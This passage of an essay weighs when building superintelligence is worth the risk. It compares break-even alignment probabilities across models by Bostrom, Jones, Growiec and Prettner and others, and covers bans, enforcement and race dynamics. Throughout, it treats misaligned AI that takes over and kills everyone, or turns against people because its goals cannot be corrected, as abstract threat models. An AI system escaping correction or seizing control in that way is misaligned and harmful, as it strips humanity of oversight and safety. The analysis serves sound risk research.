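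Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk and u(c) for the value of a year lived at consumption c. After n years of use, the chance that anyone is alive is e^(−δn), and consumption is e^(gn) times what it was. The expected value is proportional to

e^(−δn) × u(c).

Differentiating with respect to n shows when to stop. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

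The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American, who consumes around $40,000 a year and whose willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000. The loss from the first year of use is therefore 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 per cent. As people become richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and use should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

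How soon that happens depends on the curvature of u, which Jones also writes as γ. His γ applies to consumption, not years of life, so his values aren't comparable with Bostrom's 0.26. With γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same value. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with γ = 3, a quarter as much.

| Curvature, γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total risk of extinction | Years of use if the yearly risk is 2% |
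|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, v rises one-for-one with the natural logarithm of consumption. For v to go from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth, and with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so a planner with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss in the first year is worth 12 per cent of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10 per cent, so nobody in the table should start. The decision changes at a yearly risk of 10 / 6, or about 1.7 per cent, and no one can estimate the danger from AI to within a fraction of a percentage point.

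Even with log utility, a 55-fold gain in consumption makes the ratio between A and T only 1.67, because a year at today's consumption is worth 6 on this scale and a year at 55 times today's is worth 10. This puts p\* at 60 per cent. The planner who takes the one-in-three risk ends up with 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 in expectation, about 12 per cent more than the 6 he started with. A forecast of great wealth is therefore weak evidence of a large G unless it comes with an account of how much people would value that wealth.

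With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. It is 6 now and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Unlimited growth would therefore raise the value of life by a sixth. If people would otherwise stay at today's level of consumption, no risk above one in seven could be worth taking for that growth. With γ = 3, the value of a year can never exceed 6.5, and the highest risk that could be worth taking is one in thirteen.

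Jones then makes the alternative more realistic by supposing that without AI consumption would still grow at 2 per cent a year, and that adopting AI carries a single risk on the day of adoption. The largest risk worth taking is 1 − T / A, the break-even formula again. People die at 1 per cent a year in this version, and he discounts the future by a further 1 per cent net of births, so the future amounts to 1 / 0.02 = 50 discounted years for each person alive now. With γ = 2, the value of growing at rate g is

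7 × 50 − 1 / (0.02 + g).

This comes to 325 at 2 per cent growth, about 342 at 10 per cent, and 350 with an immediate jump to infinite consumption, which economists call a singularity. The world without AI, growing at 2 per cent, therefore already reaches 93 per cent of the maximum that wealth could provide. The tolerable risk is 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth and 7.1 per cent for the singularity.

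### Longer lives in the same model

The answer changes if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

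Wealth can only improve the years people already have, up to a ceiling, whereas lower mortality adds years. It raises the 50 discounted years to 1 / 0.015, or about 67, which is a third more. Even for someone who gains nothing from extra consumption, A / T is then 4/3 and the tolerable risk is 25 per cent. The figures in the bottom row come from this calculation, with a little added for growth. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units".

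Different assumptions about mortality explain most of the gap between Jones and Bostrom. Bostrom assumes the death rate falls from 2.5 to 0.07 per cent a year. With those rates, γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, Jones's formula gives a tolerable risk of 72 per cent, compared with only 4.9 per cent for growth alone. Whether a superintelligence would beat ageing therefore matters much more to this calculation than whether it would make everyone rich, and its medical gains should be compared with those that AI tools would have produced anyway.

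Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the tolerable risk of extinction, depending on what AI brings. Jones lowers the discount rate until the future without AI amounts to 182 discounted years per person. If AI brings only a singularity, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ = 2, and it goes to zero as discounting disappears, because losing a very long future outweighs a limited improvement in it. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 91 per cent. The discounted years rise from 182 to 2,000, because people in this model keep having children at the same rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow for ever. This depends heavily on endless population growth, but Jones shows that a weaker result holds without it. If a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population settles at twice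 the size, and someone who counts every life equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction in exchange.

### A planner who would tolerate almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get much smaller numbers. They consider AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people, and they think very fast growth would require letting it take over the main decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. In their model, a planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover and, say, 30 per cent with one, but a misaligned system that takes over kills everyone immediately. Their formula for the tolerable chance of misalignment is again 1 − T / A.

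With a discount rate of 3 per cent and log utility, their planner would tolerate a 45 per cent chance of misalignment. With curvature 1.5, which they regard as realistic, the figure is 0.28 per cent. (Their text gives 0.0028 per cent, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) With curvature 2, it is about one in 87,000. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety, and that the planner may prefer not to develop such AI if nobody can remove the risk.

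The planner would tolerate a little more risk if the disaster were delayed, accepting about a 1.2 per cent chance that an aligned system turns against people after fifty years because nobody could correct its goals. With 3 per cent discounting, everything after year fifty carries 22 per cent of the weight of the whole future, and 0.28 / 0.22 is about 1.2. He would even accept certain extinction, provided it came no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. Anyone shocked by this is objecting to the discount rate, which also underlies the 0.28 per cent.

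These figures are small partly because of a choice of scale. Jones sets the value of life by what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and give life at that minimum a value of zero. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, as if a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. At curvature 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, against 6 for Jones. People that far above the minimum are already close to the maximum possible utility, so more wealth justifies little risk. If the multiple is set at 16, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and the tolerable risk, with everything else unchanged, rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. That is still much less than Bostrom's planner would accept.

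Growiec and Prettner warn that applying this kind of utility function to extinction is "uncharted territory". They also expect a few company heads and politicians to make the real decision, and judge from their careers that these people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. In the formula, that would be like lowering the curvature from 1.5 to 1 or less.

Putting the results side by side shows how much the required chance of alignment varies.

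| Calculation | A / T | Break-even p\* | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 1,400 years against 40 | 35 | 3% | 97% |
| The same with diminishing returns | 13.9 | 7% | 93% |
| The same, plus 3% discounting and doubled quality of life | 2.6 | 39% | 61% |
| Bostrom: 60 years against 40 | 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| Jones: γ = 2, 10% growth, deaths halved | 1.41 | 71% | 29% |
| Jones: γ = 2, 10% growth only | 1.05 | 95% | 4.9% |
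| Growiec and Prettner: γ = 1.5, 30% growth | 1.003 | 99.7% | 0.28% |

If we read the mean answer in the latest survey of AI researchers as the risk of misalignment, the chance of alignment is 0.82. At that chance, the first five rows favour an attempt and the last two favour refusing. At 0.5, only the first three favour an attempt. None of the rows accounts for capture or misuse, which would lower A and raise every threshold.

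### When the tool-only world is worth almost nothing

The longtermist argument described earlier lies far outside this table. With a good future at 0.5 and stagnation at one billionth, p\* is two in a billion. If an attempt has a 99.9 per cent chance of killing everyone, the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of survival is still 500,000 times that threshold. Adding a 30 per cent chance of worthless capture raises p\* to about three in a billion.

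The rule would have humanity stake its existence even on a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of success, which is hard to accept. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers the reverse case, in which a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, or ten billion using Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. Häggström gives such calculations serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive, because decision theorists have long disagreed about multiplying very small probabilities by very large stakes. He thinks there is a lot to be said for longtermism but has come to see it as a detour when arguing about AI. If he is right to be wary of this reasoning as an argument for caution, people should be just as wary of it as an argument for launching.

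Diminishing returns of Bostrom's kind wouldn't be enough to justify refusing superintelligence. Raising the ratio of 500 million to the power 0.74 still leaves 2.7 million, which gives a p\* of about four in ten million. A ceiling on value like the one in Jones's model would make p\* high enough to justify refusal. If someone thinks that no future, however vast, could be more than ten times as good as a long and decent life for humanity on Earth, p\* can't be lower than 10 per cent.

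The verdict also changes if the tool-only world is worth far more than a billionth. To justify refusing an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success, T would have to be above 0.05. It could be that high, because T is also an expected value. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people with good tools would eventually spread to other stars and achieve the same good future without superintelligence. Then T is at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and p\* is 1 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, p\* is 20 per cent. A T of one billionth therefore requires near-certainty that tools could never be enough. One can reasonably believe that they are very unlikely to be enough, but that supports a threshold of perhaps 1 per cent, not two in a billion. Most people's estimates of p are above 1 per cent, so they would still favour the attempt, but somebody who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about a hurried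 launch would now refuse.

### Misaligned futures that aren't worth zero

All of these calculations set misalignment equal to extinction and give it a value of zero. When T is close to zero as well, even a slightly different M has a large effect. With T = 0 and no misuse, the break-even probability is

p\* = −M / (G − M).

| Value of misalignment, M | Break-even p\* |
|---|---|
| −G / 100 | 1% |
| −G / 10 | 9% |
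| −G / 2 | 33% |
| −G | 50% |
| −10G | 91% |

If M is minus one tenth of G, the threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent, some 45 million times the two in a billion under the longtermist values. M is an average over everything that a misaligned system might do. It would reach that level if one misaligned future in ten were as bad as the good future is good, or if one in a hundred were ten times that bad, with the rest empty in either case.

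Such an outcome would need enormous numbers of people or digital minds in lasting misery. We have no record from which to estimate how often misalignment would produce that, and it may be very rare. But the case for an astronomically large G assumes that a superintelligence could fill the stars with minds, which it could do whether or not it was aligned. Anyone who counts the best outcome at that scale has to allow that the worst could be on the same scale. People who think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness will put the worst outcomes well below −G, and their threshold can rise to 50 per cent or more even if they think those outcomes are quite unlikely. If one misaligned future in a hundred is a hundred times as bad as the good one is good, M is −G and p\* is a half.

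In the astronomical case, a captured superintelligence could be as bad as the good outcome is good (C = −G). The expected value of success, A, would then be negative if the chance of capture exceeded 50 per cent, and no chance of alignment would be high enough to justify building superintelligence.

M could also be positive, and a small positive value can have an equally large effect in the other direction. Bostrom points out that his limit of 97 per cent applies to the risk of extinction, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher, plausibly 100 per cent, since it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If it left each person a 3 per cent chance of surviving with the full 1,400 years, M would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have without it. The launch would then lengthen the average life even if the system were sure to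 be misaligned. If survivors got only their ordinary 40 years, the gain would be slight. If half of humanity survived on those terms, M would be 20 and p\* would fall from 2.9 per cent to 1.4.

On the longtermist values, humanity should prefer a certainly misaligned superintelligence to none if a misaligned future would be worth more than a billionth of the good outcome. A civilisation of AI systems that had some experiences worth having, or a small reserve where people lived well, could easily be worth that much. Successionists would welcome AI replacing humanity, but most people would see this conclusion as a sign of an earlier mistake, probably valuing 100,000 years of human life at a billionth. Once T is negligible, the decision depends on whether the average misaligned future is slightly better than nothing or somewhat worse, and there is almost no evidence about which.

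### Whose preferences the numbers describe

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's sharpest criticism concerns the people whose lives the formulas add up. He objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, an omission that he thinks "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset". He also thinks the paper gets people's preferences wrong. He doesn't expect an average person to accept a 95 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or 20 per cent, or even 1, for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question itself bizarre if asked. Someone could reply that people are confused about what they really want, and that a rapid launch would serve their true interests. Häggström calls that paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he rejects a version that offers radical life extension at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone.

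The criticism has real force against the assumption that people care only about their own years. Bostrom does consider care for friends and relatives, and expects it to come out roughly even between the old and the young, but he limits the discussion to people who are alive now. Many people also want humanity to continue. Suppose a person values that as much as K extra years of his own life. He would have it both in a tool-only world and after a successful launch, so his break-even probability is

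(40 + K) / (1,400 + K).

With K = 40 the threshold is about 6 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only when K is 1,320. Concern for humanity's future therefore justifies refusing an even gamble only if one values that future nearly as much as a personal gain of 1,360 years. If a launch would add just 20 years, though, K = 40 raises the threshold from 67 to 80 per cent.

Bostrom's formula also gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97 per cent of people. He notes that the risk in it can stand for the expected fraction of humanity killed. Jones's planner is also indifferent between the two, though Jones acknowledges that many people aren't, and that their intuition would lead to lower limits. Growiec and Prettner suggest this is because people can have children who outlive them, which makes up for some of the risk of their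 own death, while nothing makes up for the death of everybody.

Stated limits are often much lower than the ones these models produce. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction he would accept for continued AI development, at 2 per cent. If Aaronson were maximising expected value with extinction at zero, he would have to think a successful superintelligence only 2 per cent better than the world without it. Jones's planner reaches about the same limit with curvature 3 and no medical gains. Aaronson accepts some risk because other dangers threaten humanity even without AI. Häggström says only that his own limit is far below the present danger, which he puts in double digits. He warns that such a limit has to cover all of AI development, because if every new model from every company carried a 2 per cent risk,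 humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Bostrom's paper answers part of this. His simple model finds the level of risk up to which a launch would lengthen the average life, under its assumptions. It leaves out a good deal, so he builds more complicated models, and he says that even the whole analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy. He is right about the 97 per cent figure, since a limit on one measure of benefit isn't a recommendation to run the risk. Häggström regards such disclaimers as deniability, a way for Bostrom to retreat to a modest claim about what one perspective implies whenever someone attacks the bolder one. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study the perspective that favours speed and postponing the others. His criticism has some merit too, because Bostrom ends by condensing his findings into a possible practical upshot,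 which is to move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down before using it.

None of this settles how consent should work. Häggström begins with a taxi driver who proposes jumping a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The plan fails on expected value alone, since for someone with forty years left to live, saving five minutes would justify a risk of only about one in four million. But the driver does at least ask his passengers. Under the usual medical rule, each person may refuse, so any one of eight billion people could veto superintelligence, which would amount to a ban. Häggström accepts that this is too demanding. He wants collective democratic consent instead, with elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Elsewhere he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

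Voters with different prospects would have good reason to disagree. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would gain from running the AI at a 2 per cent yearly risk, while the richer one would lose even at 1 per cent. Age also divides people. Suppose two young people have 60 years left, an old one has 5, and success would give each of them 20 more. Together they have 125 years without a launch and 185 after a successful one, so launching raises their expected total if the chance of success is above 68 per cent. The young gain only if it is above 75 per cent. At 70 per cent, launching would raise the expected total, but the two young people would vote against it.

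## What a refusal would actually secure

Those voters would also need to know what they would get by voting no. The calculations so far give the tool-only world a fixed value, such as 1, 40 more years of life, or an economy growing at 2 per cent. But nobody can choose such a world, any more than they can choose a successful superintelligence. Humanity can adopt a ban, but it would then have to live with the technology the ban allows, the dangers it leaves in place, and the chance that somebody breaks it.

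### What tools could do

Aguirre expects a tool-only world to do very well. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that we may lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of full AGI, partly because people have barely begun to use the systems they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if developers never trained anything larger. Some of the best scientific systems are also narrow. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so a cap aimed at giant general models would hardly affect it. In medicine, Aguirre would rather give human experts powerful tools than replace them with a million digital geniuses.

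He concedes that immortality and cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this a real loss. Bostrom's break-even probability of 3 per cent, which compares 1,400 years of remaining life with superintelligence to 40 years without it, assumes that tools would never deliver these advances. If tools instead delivered the same medicine 30 years after a superintelligence would, about 47 per cent of people now alive would live to see it, at a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Their average remaining life would be 21 years during the wait plus 0.47 × 1,400 afterwards, or about 680 years, and the break-even probability would be 49 per cent. Even with only a one-in-five chance that tools would ever deliver this medicine, average remaining life would be about 170 years and the break-even probability 12 per cent.

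Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could come from weaker or specialised AI, or from medical research done without AI. He doubts it would come quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Some of those delays would also apply to treatments designed by a superintelligence.

Economic growth would also continue after a refusal. In Jones's simplest model, consumption grows at 10 per cent a year while people run the AI and then never grows again. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds 2 per cent annual growth whenever the AI is off. In the version closest to log utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another version, a planner who would have run the AI for a while no longer switches it on.

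A calculation with Jones's γ = 2, where a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, shows why. Discount the future at 4 per cent a year, and suppose first that nothing grows without AI. The future is then worth 6 / 0.04 = 150, so a 1 per cent risk of losing it costs 1.5. Raising consumption by 10 per cent for ever is worth 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5, and the first year of AI is a good bargain. Now let consumption grow at 2 per cent anyway. The future is worth

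7 / 0.04 − 1 / 0.06 ≈ 158,

so the same risk costs 1.58. A year of AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth beyond what people would have had, and people who will be richer anyway value the extra less, so the gain is 0.08 / 0.06, or about 1.33. The planner should leave the machine off.

Houlden finds that the change is modest when AI would make the economy grow much faster, since 2 per cent then adds little by comparison, and he warns against taking any of the figures literally. The direction of the effect is reliable, though. Anything that improves the alternative raises the chance of success that an attempt needs. In the standard example, raising T from 1 to 2 doubles the break-even probability from 0.14 to

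2 / 7.15 ≈ 0.28.

If Aguirre is right that tools can deliver almost everything people want, the threshold is much higher still. If a good superintelligent future would be only 1.5 times as good as the tool-only one, with G = 3 and T = 2, the expected value of success falls to 2.25 and p\* rises to 0.89.

How good the tools become depends on what humanity bans. Aguirre expects companies that can't build ever larger models to work on making smaller ones better and more specialised. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid much of that work, because it prohibits research that would make general AI more capable and new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a little less than DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B required. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but general-purpose AI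 would stay roughly where it was. An estimate would be inconsistent if it assumed both the tools Aguirre expects and the ban in the draft agreement.

### Dangers that remain

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. Bostrom is right that refusing superintelligence doesn't stop these deaths. But his estimate that the average person has 40 years left already includes them, so anyone who starts from T = 40 and then subtracts the daily toll as a further loss counts it twice.

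Bostrom's point about catastrophes is harder to fit into 40 years. He expects the yearly danger to humanity to rise even without superintelligence, as powerful technologies other than AI appear. If better tools raise T to 2, but there is a one-in-four chance that some other disaster destroys the tool-only world early and leaves nothing, T falls to 1.5. That removes half of the increase from better tools and makes the break-even probability 0.21.

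The tools themselves would cause some of the trouble. Somebody who wants a new chemical weapon today needs the money to hire a team of chemists and has to persuade them to do something plainly criminal. A capable and obedient AI could remove both obstacles. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough as long as developers control who uses their systems. But users can strip the safeguards from models that anyone may download, so he wants strict limits on what developers release, like those on the details of nuclear technology. In a footnote he adds that any AI capability will probably spread in the long run, and that the world doesn't yet have strong defences against the risks.

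Aguirre also expects AI tools to make fraud and impersonation easier and to feed people content made to hold their attention, and he admits that society's record with social media is discouraging. The economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators find that wages rise as machines take over more of a job's tasks, but collapse once machines have taken over too many. Keeping full AGI out could therefore preserve much of the productivity gain without the collapse, but Aguirre still thinks huge numbers of workers will probably be displaced over a period of years.

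He gives a "clear...maybe" on whether people can manage such tools. He thinks they probably can if they have the will and the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems when he was writing. A ban adopted now would leave stronger systems than those in use. Bostrom fears the years just before AGI for similar reasons. By then, specialised AI could help people make bioweapons or swarms of drones, or raise the stakes between states until they go to war. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time is more likely to be a rise than a fall. A permanent ban that stopped just short of superintelligence would hold the world at that stage. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier, before AI could automate its own development, and they expect their halt to reduce misuse, mass unemployment and conflict as well. An earlier halt would probably leave people with safer but less capable tools.

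### How a ban can go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He assigns them no probabilities and offers them as reasons for caution. Sorting them by what they would change helps with this comparison.

Some effects of a ban make it less likely to hold. Development may carry on underground, or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. Governments that sign an agreement may cheat, and accusations of cheating may lead to conflict. An exemption for national security would move the work from civilian companies into military projects, which would focus more on weapons and be less open. Such projects might also be worse at alignment, and could make it easier for someone to use AI to seize power.

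Other items on the list make the world worse even if nobody breaks the ban. Enforcing it may require a strong system of control, which could push governments towards totalitarianism. The ban might also cause a recession and general pessimism, which could lead people to see politics as a fight over a fixed stock of goods.

The ban could also make its failure more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody may train large models, AI could leap ahead when the restrictions end, and the world would have no experience with the stages in between. In the extreme case, developers could eventually run a superintelligence on ordinary consumer machines, and no government would be able to stop them.

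Several of the remaining items are harms that campaigning might cause. If activists call for a pause, nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore later warnings. A few supporters may turn violent, and the companies may unite against safety researchers. These could happen without any ban, so they don't reduce the value of a tool-only world, though they matter to anyone deciding whether to campaign for one. The list also includes a pause becoming a permanent ban, but that is the refusal whose losses are being estimated here.

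Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed ban would give up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that the ban would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course has more. They argue that if someone did align a superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people would control it. The danger that the ban itself creates still has to be counted in T.

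To enforce the ban, they would track the world's AI chips and allow no one to gather more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would check how owners use the chips. Officials would also interview the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the forbidden research. States that persisted would face sanctions and, if those failed, efforts to disrupt their projects.

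The team defends the ban on research more reluctantly than any other part. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for ten years, the total factor would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and work that now takes 945,000 chips would fit on sixteen. Limits on hardware alone would therefore become ineffective within a decade or so. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven in one step.

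Making a ban more certain tends to make the tool-only world worse, so no one can assume the safest ban and the richest tool-only world together. The draft agreement lets existing chips keep running, which preserves current AI services but would let a country that broke the agreement move fast. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force that country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but people would lose most of those services. Bostrom describes a similar choice over enforcement, in which a strict global regime would leave AI development nowhere to continue but might become tyrannical, while a loose one would let development continue among the states least willing to cooperate.

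Even then the ban might not last. Scher and colleagues name two main threats, countries that never join and secret projects run by member states, and they say it is hard to predict how well their measures would work. They imagine leaders who must one day weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

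### The chance that the ban holds

Let b be the chance that the ban holds. Write V for the value of an open attempt, pA + (1 − p)M, and V′ for the value of whatever attempt follows if the ban fails. Refusing is then worth bT + (1 − b)V′ instead of T, and the corrected loss becomes

V − bT − (1 − b)V′ = b(V − T) + (1 − b)(V − V′).

Since V − T is the old corrected loss, L, the first term is L multiplied by the chance that the ban holds. The second term is the harm a failed ban does by making the eventual attempt worse than an open one would have been.

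Take the standard example with a 10 per cent chance of alignment. The open attempt is worth 0.1 × 7.15 = 0.715, so a perfect ban, worth 1, beats it by 0.285. Now suppose the ban has only a 60 per cent chance of holding, and that a secret project would have a 5 per cent chance of producing an aligned system. Refusing is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 7.15 = 0.743,

and its advantage shrinks to about 0.03. The table shows the advantage of refusing for other values.

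| Chance that the ban holds, b | Later attempt has 10% chance of alignment | 5% chance | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| 0.6 | 0.171 | 0.028 | −0.115 |
| 0.4 | 0.114 | −0.101 | −0.315 |

If a failed ban leaves the odds of alignment unchanged, refusing is still better at every level of b, though by a smaller margin. A weak ban is worse than no ban only if its failure lowers those odds. If the secret project has a 5 per cent chance of alignment, the ban needs about a 56 per cent chance of holding to be worth adopting. Critics who say that a ban would leak therefore also have to show that the leak would do harm. Bostrom's points about military exemptions and sudden catch-up are arguments of this sort. Safety research during the ban would improve the odds.

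Secrecy could also make capture more likely. If a military project had a 60 per cent chance of ending in capture or misuse, instead of 30, success would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.3. With b at 0.6 and a 5 per cent chance of alignment, refusing would then be worth 0.686, a little less than the open attempt.

For someone who thinks alignment has an even chance, by contrast, the open attempt is worth 3.575, and a perfect ban would lose 2.575. If the ban holds with probability 0.6 and its failure doesn't change the odds of alignment, the expected loss is only 0.6 × 2.575, or about 1.5, because the attempt they wanted goes ahead when the ban fails.

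There is no record from which to estimate b for a ban on superintelligence, but a yearly failure rate helps to show what a given value assumes. If the ban had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three hundred. The same arithmetic makes permanent alignment look very difficult, and people who use it to argue against attempting superintelligence should apply it to the ban too, unless they have a reason to think that breaking the ban would become harder with time. However, the formula undervalues bans in one respect, because it leaves out the years before a failed ban broke down, which could be most of the remaining lives of the people who adopted it.

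### When one company or state refuses

All of this assumes that humanity chooses as a whole. A single company that refuses doesn't secure a tool-only world, because a rival may build the system instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They note that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because he believes it would go on without him.

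Suppose a company thinks its own system would have a 12 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's an 8 per cent chance. It also thinks that if it held back, there would be a 90 per cent chance of the rival launching. With the values of the standard example, launching first is worth 0.12 × 7.15, or about 0.86, to humanity, and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.08 × 7.15 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.61. A company that cared only about humanity would therefore launch, even though a world in which neither launched would be worth 1. The rival may reason the same way with the two percentages swapped, and they can't both be right about which of them is safer. Even if one of them is right, its argument for going ahead doesn't justify opposing a ban that would bind both.

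Critics of a moratorium say that states are in the same trap. After the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. It said that stopping unilaterally would give China an enormous advantage.

Roussel and colleagues answer with a model of two states, each of which either races or pauses. (Aguirre is one of them, so the paper isn't independent of the campaign for a prohibition.) If the winner was racing, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system and both states suffer a catastrophe. If the winner was pausing, there is no such risk. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing makes a state more likely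 to win, but it helps less as σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, increases.

Consider two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time, so it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

That is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. Pausing together is then stable, because neither state gains by breaking ranks. In general, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

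C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1,

where r is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. Pausing while the rival races takes much more fear, and in this case C has to exceed about 8.9. Between the two figures, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't.

| Equal states | Pause if the rival pauses: C above | Pause even if the rival races: C above |
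|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

On this scale, zero is the value of losing a winner-take-all race without a catastrophe. A government that considers subordination to its rival as bad as losing control of a superintelligence has C = 0 and races in every row of the table. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be worse than subordination by more than twice the value of victory has C above 2 and would pause if its rival did.

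A lead makes agreement harder. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. At C = 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival keeps racing because it will pause only if C is above about 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that asked for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that people are worried but weaker evidence about C, because a government can sign a declaration and found an institute without having to choose between a catastrophe and defeat.

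They list several simplifications in the model. The states choose once, though real governments could change course as superintelligence came closer. Only two states play, and earlier work suggests that more players would leave less room for a pause. The race ends when one side succeeds, whereas a real loser might go on to build its own system. The model also treats a country as one person with a steady view of its interests, although American administrations face an election every four years. Another simplification, which they don't list, is that pausing removes the danger completely. Scher and colleagues wouldn't expect that of a short halt.

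The pause in this model is also not a refusal. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, safely, and collects its prize. To represent forgoing, the half that each state expects from a joint pause has to give way to the value it puts on a tool-only world, say t. A state that races against a rival that has given up for good will win for certain, if superintelligence is possible at all and nobody intervenes. With the same 15 per cent risk, it expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so it will keep to the ban only if

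C > (0.85 − t) / 0.15.

If the state values a tool-only world half as much as supremacy, C has to exceed 2.3 instead of 1.6, and if it values one only a fifth as much, C has to exceed 4.3. A state that expected inspectors to find its chips and rivals to cut off its power supply would gain less from cheating, and might keep to the ban at a lower C.

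## Refusing forever compared with waiting

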